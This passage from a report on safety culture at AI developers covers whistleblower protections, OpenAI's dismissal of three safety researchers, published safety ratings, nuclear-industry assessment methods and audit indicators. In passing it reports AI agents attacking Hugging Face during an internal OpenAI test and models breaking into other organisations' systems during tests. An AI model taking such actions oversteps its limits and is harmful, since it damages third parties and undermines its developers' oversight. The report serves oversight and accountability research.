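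SB 53 addresses the complaint in the open letter, because an employee can report a danger even if the company has broken no law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. But an engineer who trains models and happens to notice a danger may fall outside the law's special protection, since managing risk is not part of the job. This is a serious limitation, because the person who first notices a fault is often not a risk specialist. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

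European law covers more people, but it is less useful for dangers that break no rule. It helps with a difficulty whistleblowers face everywhere, proving why an employer dismissed them. Under the directive, once an employee shows that they made a report and were then treated badly, the employer must prove that it had another reason for the treatment. It is less certain how far this would help someone employed in San Francisco. The Code's promise not to retaliate is weaker than either law, because the Code lists it only as an example of how a company might show a healthy risk culture.

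The US bill would protect contractors, whom SB 53's special provisions do not cover. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had publicly criticised the speed or conduct of AI development. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company's inquiry began after a September article about the design of its new Astra model. OpenAI suspected that the three had passed model design details to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.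 Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a private messaging app.

OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the work required a high degree of trust. It did not publish details of the breach.

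All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He says managers told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' written reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

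Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her the reason was her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The Wall Street Journal* that the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

The company may have a good case that it has not made public. Model designs are valuable, and an employer that suspects a leak has reason to worry about disappearing messages. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* also gives some evidence that the firings were not simply retaliation for public criticism, since Balesni and Korbak kept their jobs for about three weeks after posting their views. On 10 September, Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI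 was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that the company allowed him to say so.

There is also evidence for the researchers' account. They had been arguing inside OpenAI for more outside scrutiny and against designs that would make models harder to monitor, and the company dismissed them over their contact with an outsider. Retaliation would be more plausible if only safety researchers lost their jobs for using Signal with disappearing messages, while the rule would look genuine if OpenAI had also dismissed people who used it that way to talk to suppliers or recruiters. OpenAI says the use of Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals.

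In Reason's account of a just culture, staff need to know what behaviour is unacceptable before they can fairly be blamed for it. Keeping the reasons for the dismissals secret fails this test even if the dismissals were deserved, because other employees cannot learn what to avoid. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns, and he wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also protect secrets. Without them, cautious employees may tell an auditor as little as possible, which would weaken the assurance that the EU Code expects a developer to provide.

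Whistleblower law might not have helped the researchers. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to METR. Their internal warnings might qualify, but the researchers would have to show that the warnings concerned a specific and substantial danger and contributed to their dismissal.

OpenAI has faced similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed a Superalignment researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Several disputed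 cases are more suspicious than one, but they do not prove retaliation, because people who object often are more likely to have a current objection when they lose their jobs for another reason.

### Departures as evidence

Public resignations are an imperfect guide to a company's safety culture, because those who leave and speak are not a representative sample of its staff. Most people who leave a company say nothing in public, and journalists are more likely to cover a safety researcher who resigns in alarm than one who leaves for a better salary. A current employee who is broadly satisfied but worried about one project has a financial reason not to mention it, because bad publicity could reduce the value of their shares. Silence or praise from current employees is therefore weak evidence that all is well.

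The number of public critics a company has also depends on how safe its employees feel speaking out. Suppose one company has 100 alarmed employees, of whom 1 in 50 speaks out, and another has 20, of whom 1 in 4 does. The first will have two public critics and the second five, even though the first has five times as many alarmed employees.

Wang and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to slow the pace of AI development. In a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that this was about 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier developers. If her guess is right, concern extends well beyond a few people who resigned. But signing a petition about the whole industry differs from reporting that one's own employer ignores danger, and employees who did not sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the petition.

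Turnover figures avoid some of these problems because they include people who leave quietly, but they need a baseline. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI lost about 14 of 30 long-term safety researchers. If 15 per cent of researchers normally left each year, a team of 30 would lose four or five. At 30 per cent, it would lose nine on average, and would lose 14 or more by chance about once in 25 years. The real baseline might be even higher, since companies were competing fiercely for AI researchers. The best comparison would be with OpenAI's other research teams over the same months.

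Transformer's count has the advantage of starting from an existing list. Of the ten people credited with research or policy work on a Superalignment announcement in December 2023, only three were still at OpenAI in May 2024. Even at a turnover of 30 per cent a year, one or two would normally have left by then. The sample is small, and Transformer chose which announcement to examine, but ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain seven departures. One obvious possible cause is the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, which raised questions about trust and power as well as safety.

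The reasons people give for leaving are more useful than the number who leave, and some are easier to check than others. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". He was warning about the race between companies, so his statement is little evidence of whether Anthropic follows its own procedures. David Robinson made a more specific complaint when he left OpenAI over its reliance on iterative deployment, but much of it is a judgement about what future models will require. Leike's claim about computing power is easier to test, because OpenAI could compare the team's allocation with what it had promised. The emails that two employees sent before the Hugging Face attack are better evidence still, because the employees wrote without hindsight and did not have to resign to give their warning.

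## Rating companies from published documents

Most outsiders cannot question an AI company's staff, but they can read its published safety framework. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, has scored the frameworks of twelve companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their frameworks and many other things, including research, lawsuits and the treatment of whistleblowers. Scores make companies easy to compare, but a company that describes a good safety culture in its documents may not have one.

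### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Working at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues turned practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking into 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score. The last column of the table gives the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Best practices combined |
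|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers, and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and which test results call for stronger safeguards | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and checks that they still work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Decision-making, challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and openness | 20% | 75% |
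| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

Each criterion has a checklist. A company scores 0 per cent if its framework does not mention the subject and 10 per cent for a bare mention. The other possible scores are 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than vague ones such as "we may consider".

Stelling and colleagues explain each of the 780 scores, quote any relevant passages and suggest improvements. Their comments total more than 100,000 words and let readers check the basis for any score they disagree with. One criterion is whether a company has described the maximum risk it will accept. Meta scored 75 per cent because it listed specific outcomes that it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

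Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them for consistency. The scores still involve some judgement, and the choice between "partially" and "moderately" addressed changes a criterion's score by 25 points. If all 65 criteria counted equally, that choice would change a company's overall score by about 0.4 of a point. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33, a gap that a few borderline decisions could reverse. Cohere, a developer of AI for businesses, came last with 8 per cent.

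The combined score of 54 per cent is three times the median, which suggests that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The score is probably slightly too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also selects the most generous judgements. On 16 of the criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

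Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field this young, but this excuses some dimensions more than others. Nobody has a settled way to measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so it is unsurprising that even the combined score for risk analysis is only 39 per cent. Banks and airlines, however, have long had risk officers, auditors and board committees, so the gap between 20 and 75 per cent in governance looks more like a failure to adopt known practices than a lack of knowledge.

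### Governance and culture scores

The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0 per cent. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions to train or release models. Three companies scored 25 per cent for less clearly defined posts, and the other eight scored 0 per cent. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's officer takes risks or checks the people who do, a distinction that matters in the three lines model.

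Seven companies also scored nothing for internal audit. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews test results and recommends what to do next. OpenAI scored only 50 per cent for the ability to challenge management, because its leaders can make decisions without the group.

Three of the governance criteria concern culture. They cover the tone leaders set, whether attention to risk is part of everyday work, and whether staff can speak up. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on the second, which Stelling and colleagues call risk culture. NVIDIA, which makes most of its money from AI chips but also trains models, scored highest with 75 per cent. Its framework describes regular safety drills, interviews with engineers about early signs of risk, and efforts to make risk awareness part of daily work.

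Habits like these make up a safety culture, and they are more informative than a statement of values. But NVIDIA earned its score by describing the drills, and the researchers did not check whether any took place. A low score is also ambiguous, because many frameworks deal mainly with dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a company with careful staff may not have thought to describe their habits in one.

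### The case of xAI

xAI did well on culture. The table shows what earned it each score.

| Criterion | Evidence in xAI's framework | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership tone | A statement that xAI "seriously considers safety and security", with warnings about misuse and loss of control | 50% |
| Risk culture | A possible survey of employees about future developments in AI | 50% |
| Speaking up | Protection for whistleblowers, including those who tell government agencies about imminent threats | 75% |

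If the three criteria count equally, xAI averages 58 per cent for culture, from scores of 50, 50 and 75, and Anthropic averages 63 per cent, from scores of 50, 50 and 90. Any other weights would still put xAI between 50 and 75 per cent. On these scores, the two companies' cultures look similar.

Experts who considered xAI's conduct as well as its documents reached a very different conclusion. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for governance and accountability and Anthropic a B. Its reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. They also criticised the company over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce child sexual abuse material on a large scale and to make fake nude images of people, including minors.

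Stelling and colleagues give their own example of the gap. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. In cybersecurity tests, Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds that xAI had set in a draft of the framework. The final version, released the month after the model, omitted them.

SaferAI may still have scored xAI's framework correctly, because its method measures what a company has written. Stelling and colleagues accept that the method may "overrate Providers with detailed commitments and poor follow-through". It may also underrate companies that work carefully but publish little. The method does not measure quality either, so a company can score well for promising an outside audit even if it then picks an incompetent auditor.

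xAI's overall score was only 16 per cent, so anyone who read the whole rating would not have thought it a model company. The mistake would be to treat the culture criteria as a measurement of culture. Written promises are still useful, because outsiders could see that xAI had broken its word over Grok 4 only because it had given it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its Index twice a year. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collects evidence from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud,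 DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then across domains. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, on a scale where an A is 4.0. Mistral scored lowest with 0.33.

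The Index can consider conduct that SaferAI's method ignores, which is useful in its section on whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, while Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some information about their arrangements. Reviewers credited companies for offering several ways to report a concern, some anonymous, and some protection against retaliation. The policies were much weaker on how companies would investigate reports.

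The reviewers also compared policies with how companies had treated people who objected. They judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. Meta, for example, lost marks for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies, though a lack of reports is weak evidence of a healthy culture.

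The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies tell it for the Index, and it admits that its reliance on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Letter grades can also make small changes look important. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C when its overall score fell from 2.31 in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28 in the July edition.

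One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could be careful without doing either. A company that doesn't answer the survey also leaves the reviewers with less evidence. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and its overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Part of that fall may reflect missing information rather than worse conduct.

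Mistral objected that the Index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The company releases models that anyone can download and modify, so some safeguards that other companies use are harder for it to maintain. But a company that releases open models can still publish a whistleblowing policy and say who can stop a launch.

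### How far the ratings agree

Five companies appear in both ratings.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | Index, overall | SaferAI, governance | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | 12% | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | 15% | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | 16% | F |

The overall rankings by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one point apart in SaferAI's rating. Two random rankings of five companies would match this closely only about 4 per cent of the time. However, the institute's reviewers chose their own grades but used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when assessing safety frameworks, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

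The ratings agree less about governance, the part of each closest to culture. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they put the other three companies in opposite orders. Stelling and colleagues explain their results differ from other ratings because they look only at commitments in frameworks.

For example, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25 per cent on speaking up because its framework referred to a whistleblowing policy but did not promise to protect people from retaliation. xAI made such a promise and scored 75 per cent. Yet the Future of Life Institute found a published whistleblowing policy at OpenAI and none at xAI. Employees deciding whether to report a danger would need to know about both the promise and the policy and, most importantly, what happened to the last person who complained.

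### Whether the scores predict incidents

Neither organisation has tested its scores against later incidents. The events of 2026 offer a rough check. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which led both ratings, broke into other organisations' systems during tests. These incidents do not show that the ratings have the companies in the wrong order, because disclosed incidents are a poor basis for comparing companies, and companies with the most capable models have more opportunities for incidents of this kind.

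The Future of Life Institute published the July edition of its report a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The report's comments were more useful than its grades. OpenAI had disclosed that staff used a model widely inside the company before outsiders finished testing it, and the institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks before such use. The attack came from an internal test rather than staff use, but in both cases a model could cause harm before its release. Yet the institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. It noted that no other company had disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, so the others may have done no better.

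SaferAI's results fit the same pattern. Protection against loss of control was the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 30 per cent. SaferAI thus identified a weakness across the industry, but its scores gave no reason to expect that OpenAI would be the company to suffer from it. Even the industry-wide finding was only a modest success as a prediction, because most scores were so low that almost any incident would have exposed a weakness that SaferAI had already marked down.

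Properly testing whether the ratings predict incidents would require many more companies. With twelve companies, a correlation must reach about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and with nine, about 0.67. In the survey of nuclear sites, no correlation between overall culture scores and performance was stronger than −0.45. Even if the ratings predicted incidents equally well, a study of these companies would probably not detect the relationship.

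### Raising a score by rewriting

Both organisations hope that public comparison will push companies to improve. The Future of Life Institute wants to create reputational pressure to counter the commercial rewards for cutting corners. But this pressure also gives companies a reason to improve their documents, which is easier than improving their conduct. Stelling and colleagues recognise that companies may make strong commitments mainly for reputational reasons.

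SaferAI's scores are easy to change because they depend entirely on the wording of published documents. Google DeepMind's score for advice and challenge fell when its framework stopped naming its internal councils, and it would have fallen whether or not the councils still met. The company could likewise recover the lost marks by restoring a sentence, and SaferAI could not tell whether that sentence described a new committee or an existing one.

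G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall with 24 per cent. It scored 90 per cent for its risk committee, for outside audits and for letting staff speak up. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. That help may have led G42 to adopt better practices, but SaferAI has firm views on what a framework should contain, so G42's high scores are weaker evidence about its conduct than if it had written the framework alone.

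Rewriting a framework has less effect on a company's grade in the Index, which also counts lawsuits and news reports, but it can still help. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ in July 2026. The institute credited Meta's more detailed framework but criticised the company for suppressing dissent.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between December 2025 and July 2026, even though in February it dropped its pledge to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the weakening of such commitments. The Future of Life Institute reports that one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But reviewers valued the framework's detailed definitions and its provision for outside reviews of risk reports. The rise was only a third of a grade, and a new reviewer had joined the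 panel, so it may mean little. Still, it suggests that a company can make up elsewhere for the marks it loses by weakening its most important promise.

SaferAI's score of 34 per cent applies to Anthropic's policy before this change, not to the current version. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues intend to keep their criteria fixed so that scores from different years are comparable. Fixed criteria make it easier to notice when a company has weakened its wording, but they also give companies a stable target, with the suggestions for improvement serving as instructions for reaching it.

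One company could follow those instructions sincerely, appointing a risk officer, setting up an audit and holding the drills it describes, while another published the same sentences and changed nothing. Records such as minutes showing that the risk officer stopped a launch, or an auditor's list of faults with the dates staff fixed them, would help to tell the two apart. Companies seldom publish such records, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot distinguish the two cases without independent auditing.

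## Assessing a culture from the inside

An assessor who can question staff, sit in on meetings and read internal records is more likely to learn whether a company keeps the promises in its documents. Nuclear regulators and operators have developed methods for this, and some of these methods would suit AI developers.

### Five methods

The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) describes five ways for a nuclear organisation to study its own culture. It recommends using several, because each has weaknesses that the others can partly offset.

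| Method | What it can reveal | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | How the organisation means to work and who has authority | Staff may have written the documents to satisfy outsiders |
| Questionnaire | How opinions differ between teams and ranks | The figures look more precise than they are |
| Observation | What people do at work | People behave differently when someone is watching |
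| Focus group | How colleagues discuss a problem and who dominates | Powerful participants can inhibit the others |
| Interview | How one person thinks and what they avoid | The interviewee is not anonymous and may hold back |

A typical team has 8 to 12 members from different ranks and departments, including at least one specialist in safety culture. They apply each method separately, describe what they found without judging it, and only then compare it with a standard. For example, assessors who attend five launch meetings at an AI developer might record that no junior employee spoke after the head of product had given an opinion. Saying that junior staff are afraid of the head of product would be an interpretation, and it could be wrong if they had already sent their objections in writing. Interviews and messages would help the assessors check it.

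Insiders know the organisation and tend to feel responsible for improving it, but they also share its blind spots. The IAEA therefore advises organisations to get outside help with their first self-assessments and to use independent assessments as well. It suggests a full assessment every two or three years, with a follow-up 6 to 18 months later to check whether managers have acted on the findings.

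The IAEA warns that managers may delegate a self-assessment entirely and lose interest, use the findings to blame people, or respond to every problem with more training and longer procedures. It also warns against treating the results as a report card, because it considers each culture unique and believes that no two can be compared directly. The survey of 63 US nuclear sites suggests that some comparison is possible, since sites with better scores had fewer unplanned shutdowns. But those sites all ran similar plants and answered the same questions. If two AI companies each wrote their own survey, their scores could not be compared in the same way.

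### How a regulator checks

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has its own procedure for assessing culture at plants where poor performance has prompted a special inspection. Inspectors must examine each trait of a good safety culture with at least two methods, and at least two assessors must collect the information independently. Agreement between methods makes a finding more likely to be valid, and agreement between assessors means it probably does not depend on who asked the questions. The regulator also chooses focus group members at random, so managers cannot select only satisfied employees.

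Much of the procedure compares what managers say with what they reward. Inspectors read a sample of performance reviews, with names removed, to see whether they mention safety decisions or only output. They ask how the company sets managers' pay, and look in the minutes of budget meetings for signs that safety took priority over cost. While observing work, they can count how often supervisors mention deadlines compared with safety, and note whether anyone discussed the conditions for abandoning a job. An assessor at an AI developer could do all this with few changes, for example by reading the next performance review of a tester who had delayed a launch.

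Inspectors may also study a single event in depth, such as a prominent disciplinary case, to find out whether it made other people afraid to raise concerns. The NRC acknowledges that they cannot generalise from one case. Still, such a study at OpenAI could test Tomek Korbak's claim that former colleagues became afraid to speak after his dismissal. Inspectors disregard low morale at a plant unless it contributes significantly to weaknesses in safety.

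Routine performance indicators are a poor substitute for assessing a culture from the inside. As of March 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had made no finding worse than green, the best rating, and all of the plant's performance indicators were also green. That month, severe corrosion was discovered in the lid of its reactor vessel, according to testimony by NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The IAEA later listed Davis-Besse among the events to which a weak safety culture had contributed.

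### Peer review after Three Mile Island

US nuclear operators also inspect one another. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a presidential panel. By about 2011, its inspectors were visiting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites for five or six weeks every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*.

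Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to the involvement of chief executives and to harsh but private criticism. All the operators' chief executives had to attend a meeting about the results, where those with poorly performing plants explained what had gone wrong and how they would fix it. One utility chairman, Michael Morris, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. He also thought operators "sink or swim together", because an accident at one plant could damage them all.

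The industry credits INPO with much of its later success. US reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after the accident, and more than 90 per cent in the three years before 2010. But these figures measure output, and many other things changed over those three decades. Most of the people Claims Journal quotes praising INPO worked for utilities, INPO itself or the industry's policy organisation. The reviews had also been running for about two decades when the corrosion at Davis-Besse was discovered.

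Internal audits in the same industry did worse. The Union of Concerned Scientists (1998), an advocacy group, studied more than 200 problems at the plants it monitored and found that the plants' own auditors had identified none of them. Workers found some, NRC inspectors found others, and some became obvious when equipment broke. Federal law required the plants to have these auditors, but the plants got very little from meeting that requirement.

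Peer reviewers can also go too easy on the companies they review. Devanney, a critic of INPO, argues that the large utilities effectively control INPO and that it has no competitor. This is one reason to have a regulator as well. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* describes self-policing as a supplement to strong government regulation, useful because a government body could never match the industry's expertise and operational knowledge.

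A similar body for AI would have the advantage that there are few frontier developers, so their chief executives could all meet in one room. But these companies compete fiercely for customers and staff, and reviewers from a rival would see valuable secrets. Joint decisions to delay products could also raise antitrust problems. Oil & Gas Journal mentions both obstacles in the oil industry and notes that antitrust is less of a concern for regulated utilities. The benefits could still be large. Anthropic looked for its own testing incidents only after OpenAI's became public, and a review body could have passed on that lesson without a scandal.

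### Europe's indicators of a healthy risk culture

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* promise, in Measure 8.3, to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code gives seven examples of what would indicate one:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risks have enough independence to do so without bias.
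- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
- Nobody suffers retaliation for giving the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

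The indicators about surveys and reporting channels are the most demanding, because a company cannot meet them by publishing a policy. But the Code sets no minimum response rate for surveys and no deadline for handling internal reports. A company could ask its staff easy questions, get favourable answers from half of them and claim a healthy culture.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers that build the most advanced models. xAI has signed only that chapter, so it has made the same promise about culture as Anthropic. Meta is not on the list. Developers that have not signed must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

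The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, receives more information about models than about culture. Signatories must give it a report on each model by launch, redacted only where national security law requires it. The office may allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report. Signatories must also record the key decisions in their risk management and show the office these records on request. An official could therefore ask who decided to launch a model after a warning, and on what grounds. The answers would reveal more about the company's culture than a description of its reporting channel.

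The Code also sets deadlines for telling the AI Office about serious incidents. A company has two days if its model helped to cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. By comparison, OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it.

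The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, so they would not have covered the 54 days OpenAI took to record the Medicare breach. A company that seldom checked its logs could meet every deadline. The reports also go to regulators, so the victim of an attack might still have to wait.

### American guidance and proposals for audits

The US standards agency, NIST, has a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One item, GOVERN 4.1, calls for policies and practices that foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset". The guidance for this item, as copied in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-4.1*, recommends *effective challenge*, in which experts question important design decisions and have enough authority to change them. This is a useful test for meetings where everyone may speak but only one person's opinion affects the decision. The guidance also suggests documenting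 whether the organisation has a process for reporting incidents and near misses. Unlike the Code, it does not suggest checking whether people use the process, so an organisation could say it has one even if its reporting system contained no reports.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. Outside audits are one way to provide that pressure. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to staff, governance records and figures on how a company divides its computing power. Such figures could have settled the dispute over how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received.

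Their proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and assess the risks of the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet provide the third or fourth level.

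Brundage and colleagues class safety culture as slow to change. They propose assessing it in depth from time to time, while using software to continuously monitor faster-changing things such as model behaviour. They also propose extra reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. Reorganising the safety staff or dismissing prominent critics should probably count as major events too, because either could change within weeks what people are willing to say.

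Wasil, Clymer and colleagues go further in *Affirmative safety* (2024), arguing that the developer of a high-risk system should have to prove that the system's risks are below limits set by a regulator. Most of the proof would be technical, but they suggest that a developer might also have to present evidence of its safety culture, or score highly enough in an independent assessment. They model this on the IAEA's assessments and cite its 2016 guide, although the IAEA warns in that guide against using the results as a report card. If a company needed a certain score to launch a model, employees would know that an honest complaint could cost them their bonuses. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the company to be assessed and to fix any problems found, without setting a pass mark.

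Embedded evaluators, such as the METR staff whom Anthropic has agreed to admit, could learn things that visiting auditors would miss. People may behave carefully during a two-day visit but can hardly keep it up for half a year. An embedded evaluator might notice that nobody attends the weekly risk meeting when a launch is close, or that a tester's warning goes unanswered. However, METR specialises in testing models, and the IAEA stresses that assessing a culture takes skills from psychology and sociology. Long-term evaluators may also grow fond of their hosts or start to see the company's habits as normal.

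### Indicators for an AI developer

The table lists measures that an assessor with inside access could use. Some are *leading indicators*, such as unfinished tests, which can be observed before any harm occurs. Others are *lagging indicators*, such as the time taken to notify a victim, which are available only after something has gone wrong. The list draws on the NRC's procedure, the EU Code and the incidents of 2026. As with the published ratings, there are too few frontier developers to test whether these measures predict harm.

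| Stage | What to measure | An immature result | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Share of known hazards with a named owner | Many have no owner, or belong to "everyone" | The owner may lack time or authority |
| Design | Plans that changed after a challenge from outside the team | None | Teams may make trivial changes for the record |
| Development | Share of planned safety tests finished before the launch decision | Falls when a deadline is close | Managers can plan fewer tests |
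| Development | Share of staff who feel free to object | Low among the people who test models | Frightened staff may not answer |
| Development | Share of reported concerns closed, and how quickly | Serious concerns stay open for months | Managers may close a concern without fixing anything |
| Development | Performance reviews that mention safety decisions | Reviews mention only speed and output | Managers can paste in a standard sentence |
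| Deployment | Launches delayed on safety grounds | None in many launches | A careful company may fix faults early, and a late one may blame safety |
| Deployment | Who detected each incident first | Usually victims or journalists | Incidents that nobody detected are missing |
| Deployment | Days from learning of an incident to notifying those affected | Weeks | Slow detection does not count |
| All stages | Near misses reported by staff | Hardly any | A rise can mean more danger or more candour |

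A single figure from this table proves little. Suppose each of a company's models has a 20 per cent chance of needing a delay on safety grounds. Even if managers always delayed a launch when necessary, there would be about an 11 per cent chance of no delays in ten launches. An assessor who finds no delays should therefore read the test results for those launches and check whether the company should have delayed any of them.

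The number of closed concerns can also mislead. If a company closed 48 of the 50 concerns its staff raised, its closure rate of 96 per cent would look excellent even if the two left open were the most dangerous. Managers might also have closed some of the 48 by wrongly dismissing them as false alarms, as Anthropic's reviewers did with correct warnings about its training environments. An auditor could pick 15 closed concerns at random, check what changed, and ask the people who raised them whether the problems were fixed.

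### What a survey can miss

Suppose 60 of a team's 100 members answer an anonymous survey, and 54 of them say they feel free to object to a decision. The company reports that 90 per cent of respondents feel free to object. The figure for the whole team would be 74 per cent if half of the 40 people who did not answer feel the same way, 54 per cent if none of them do, and 94 per cent if all of them do.

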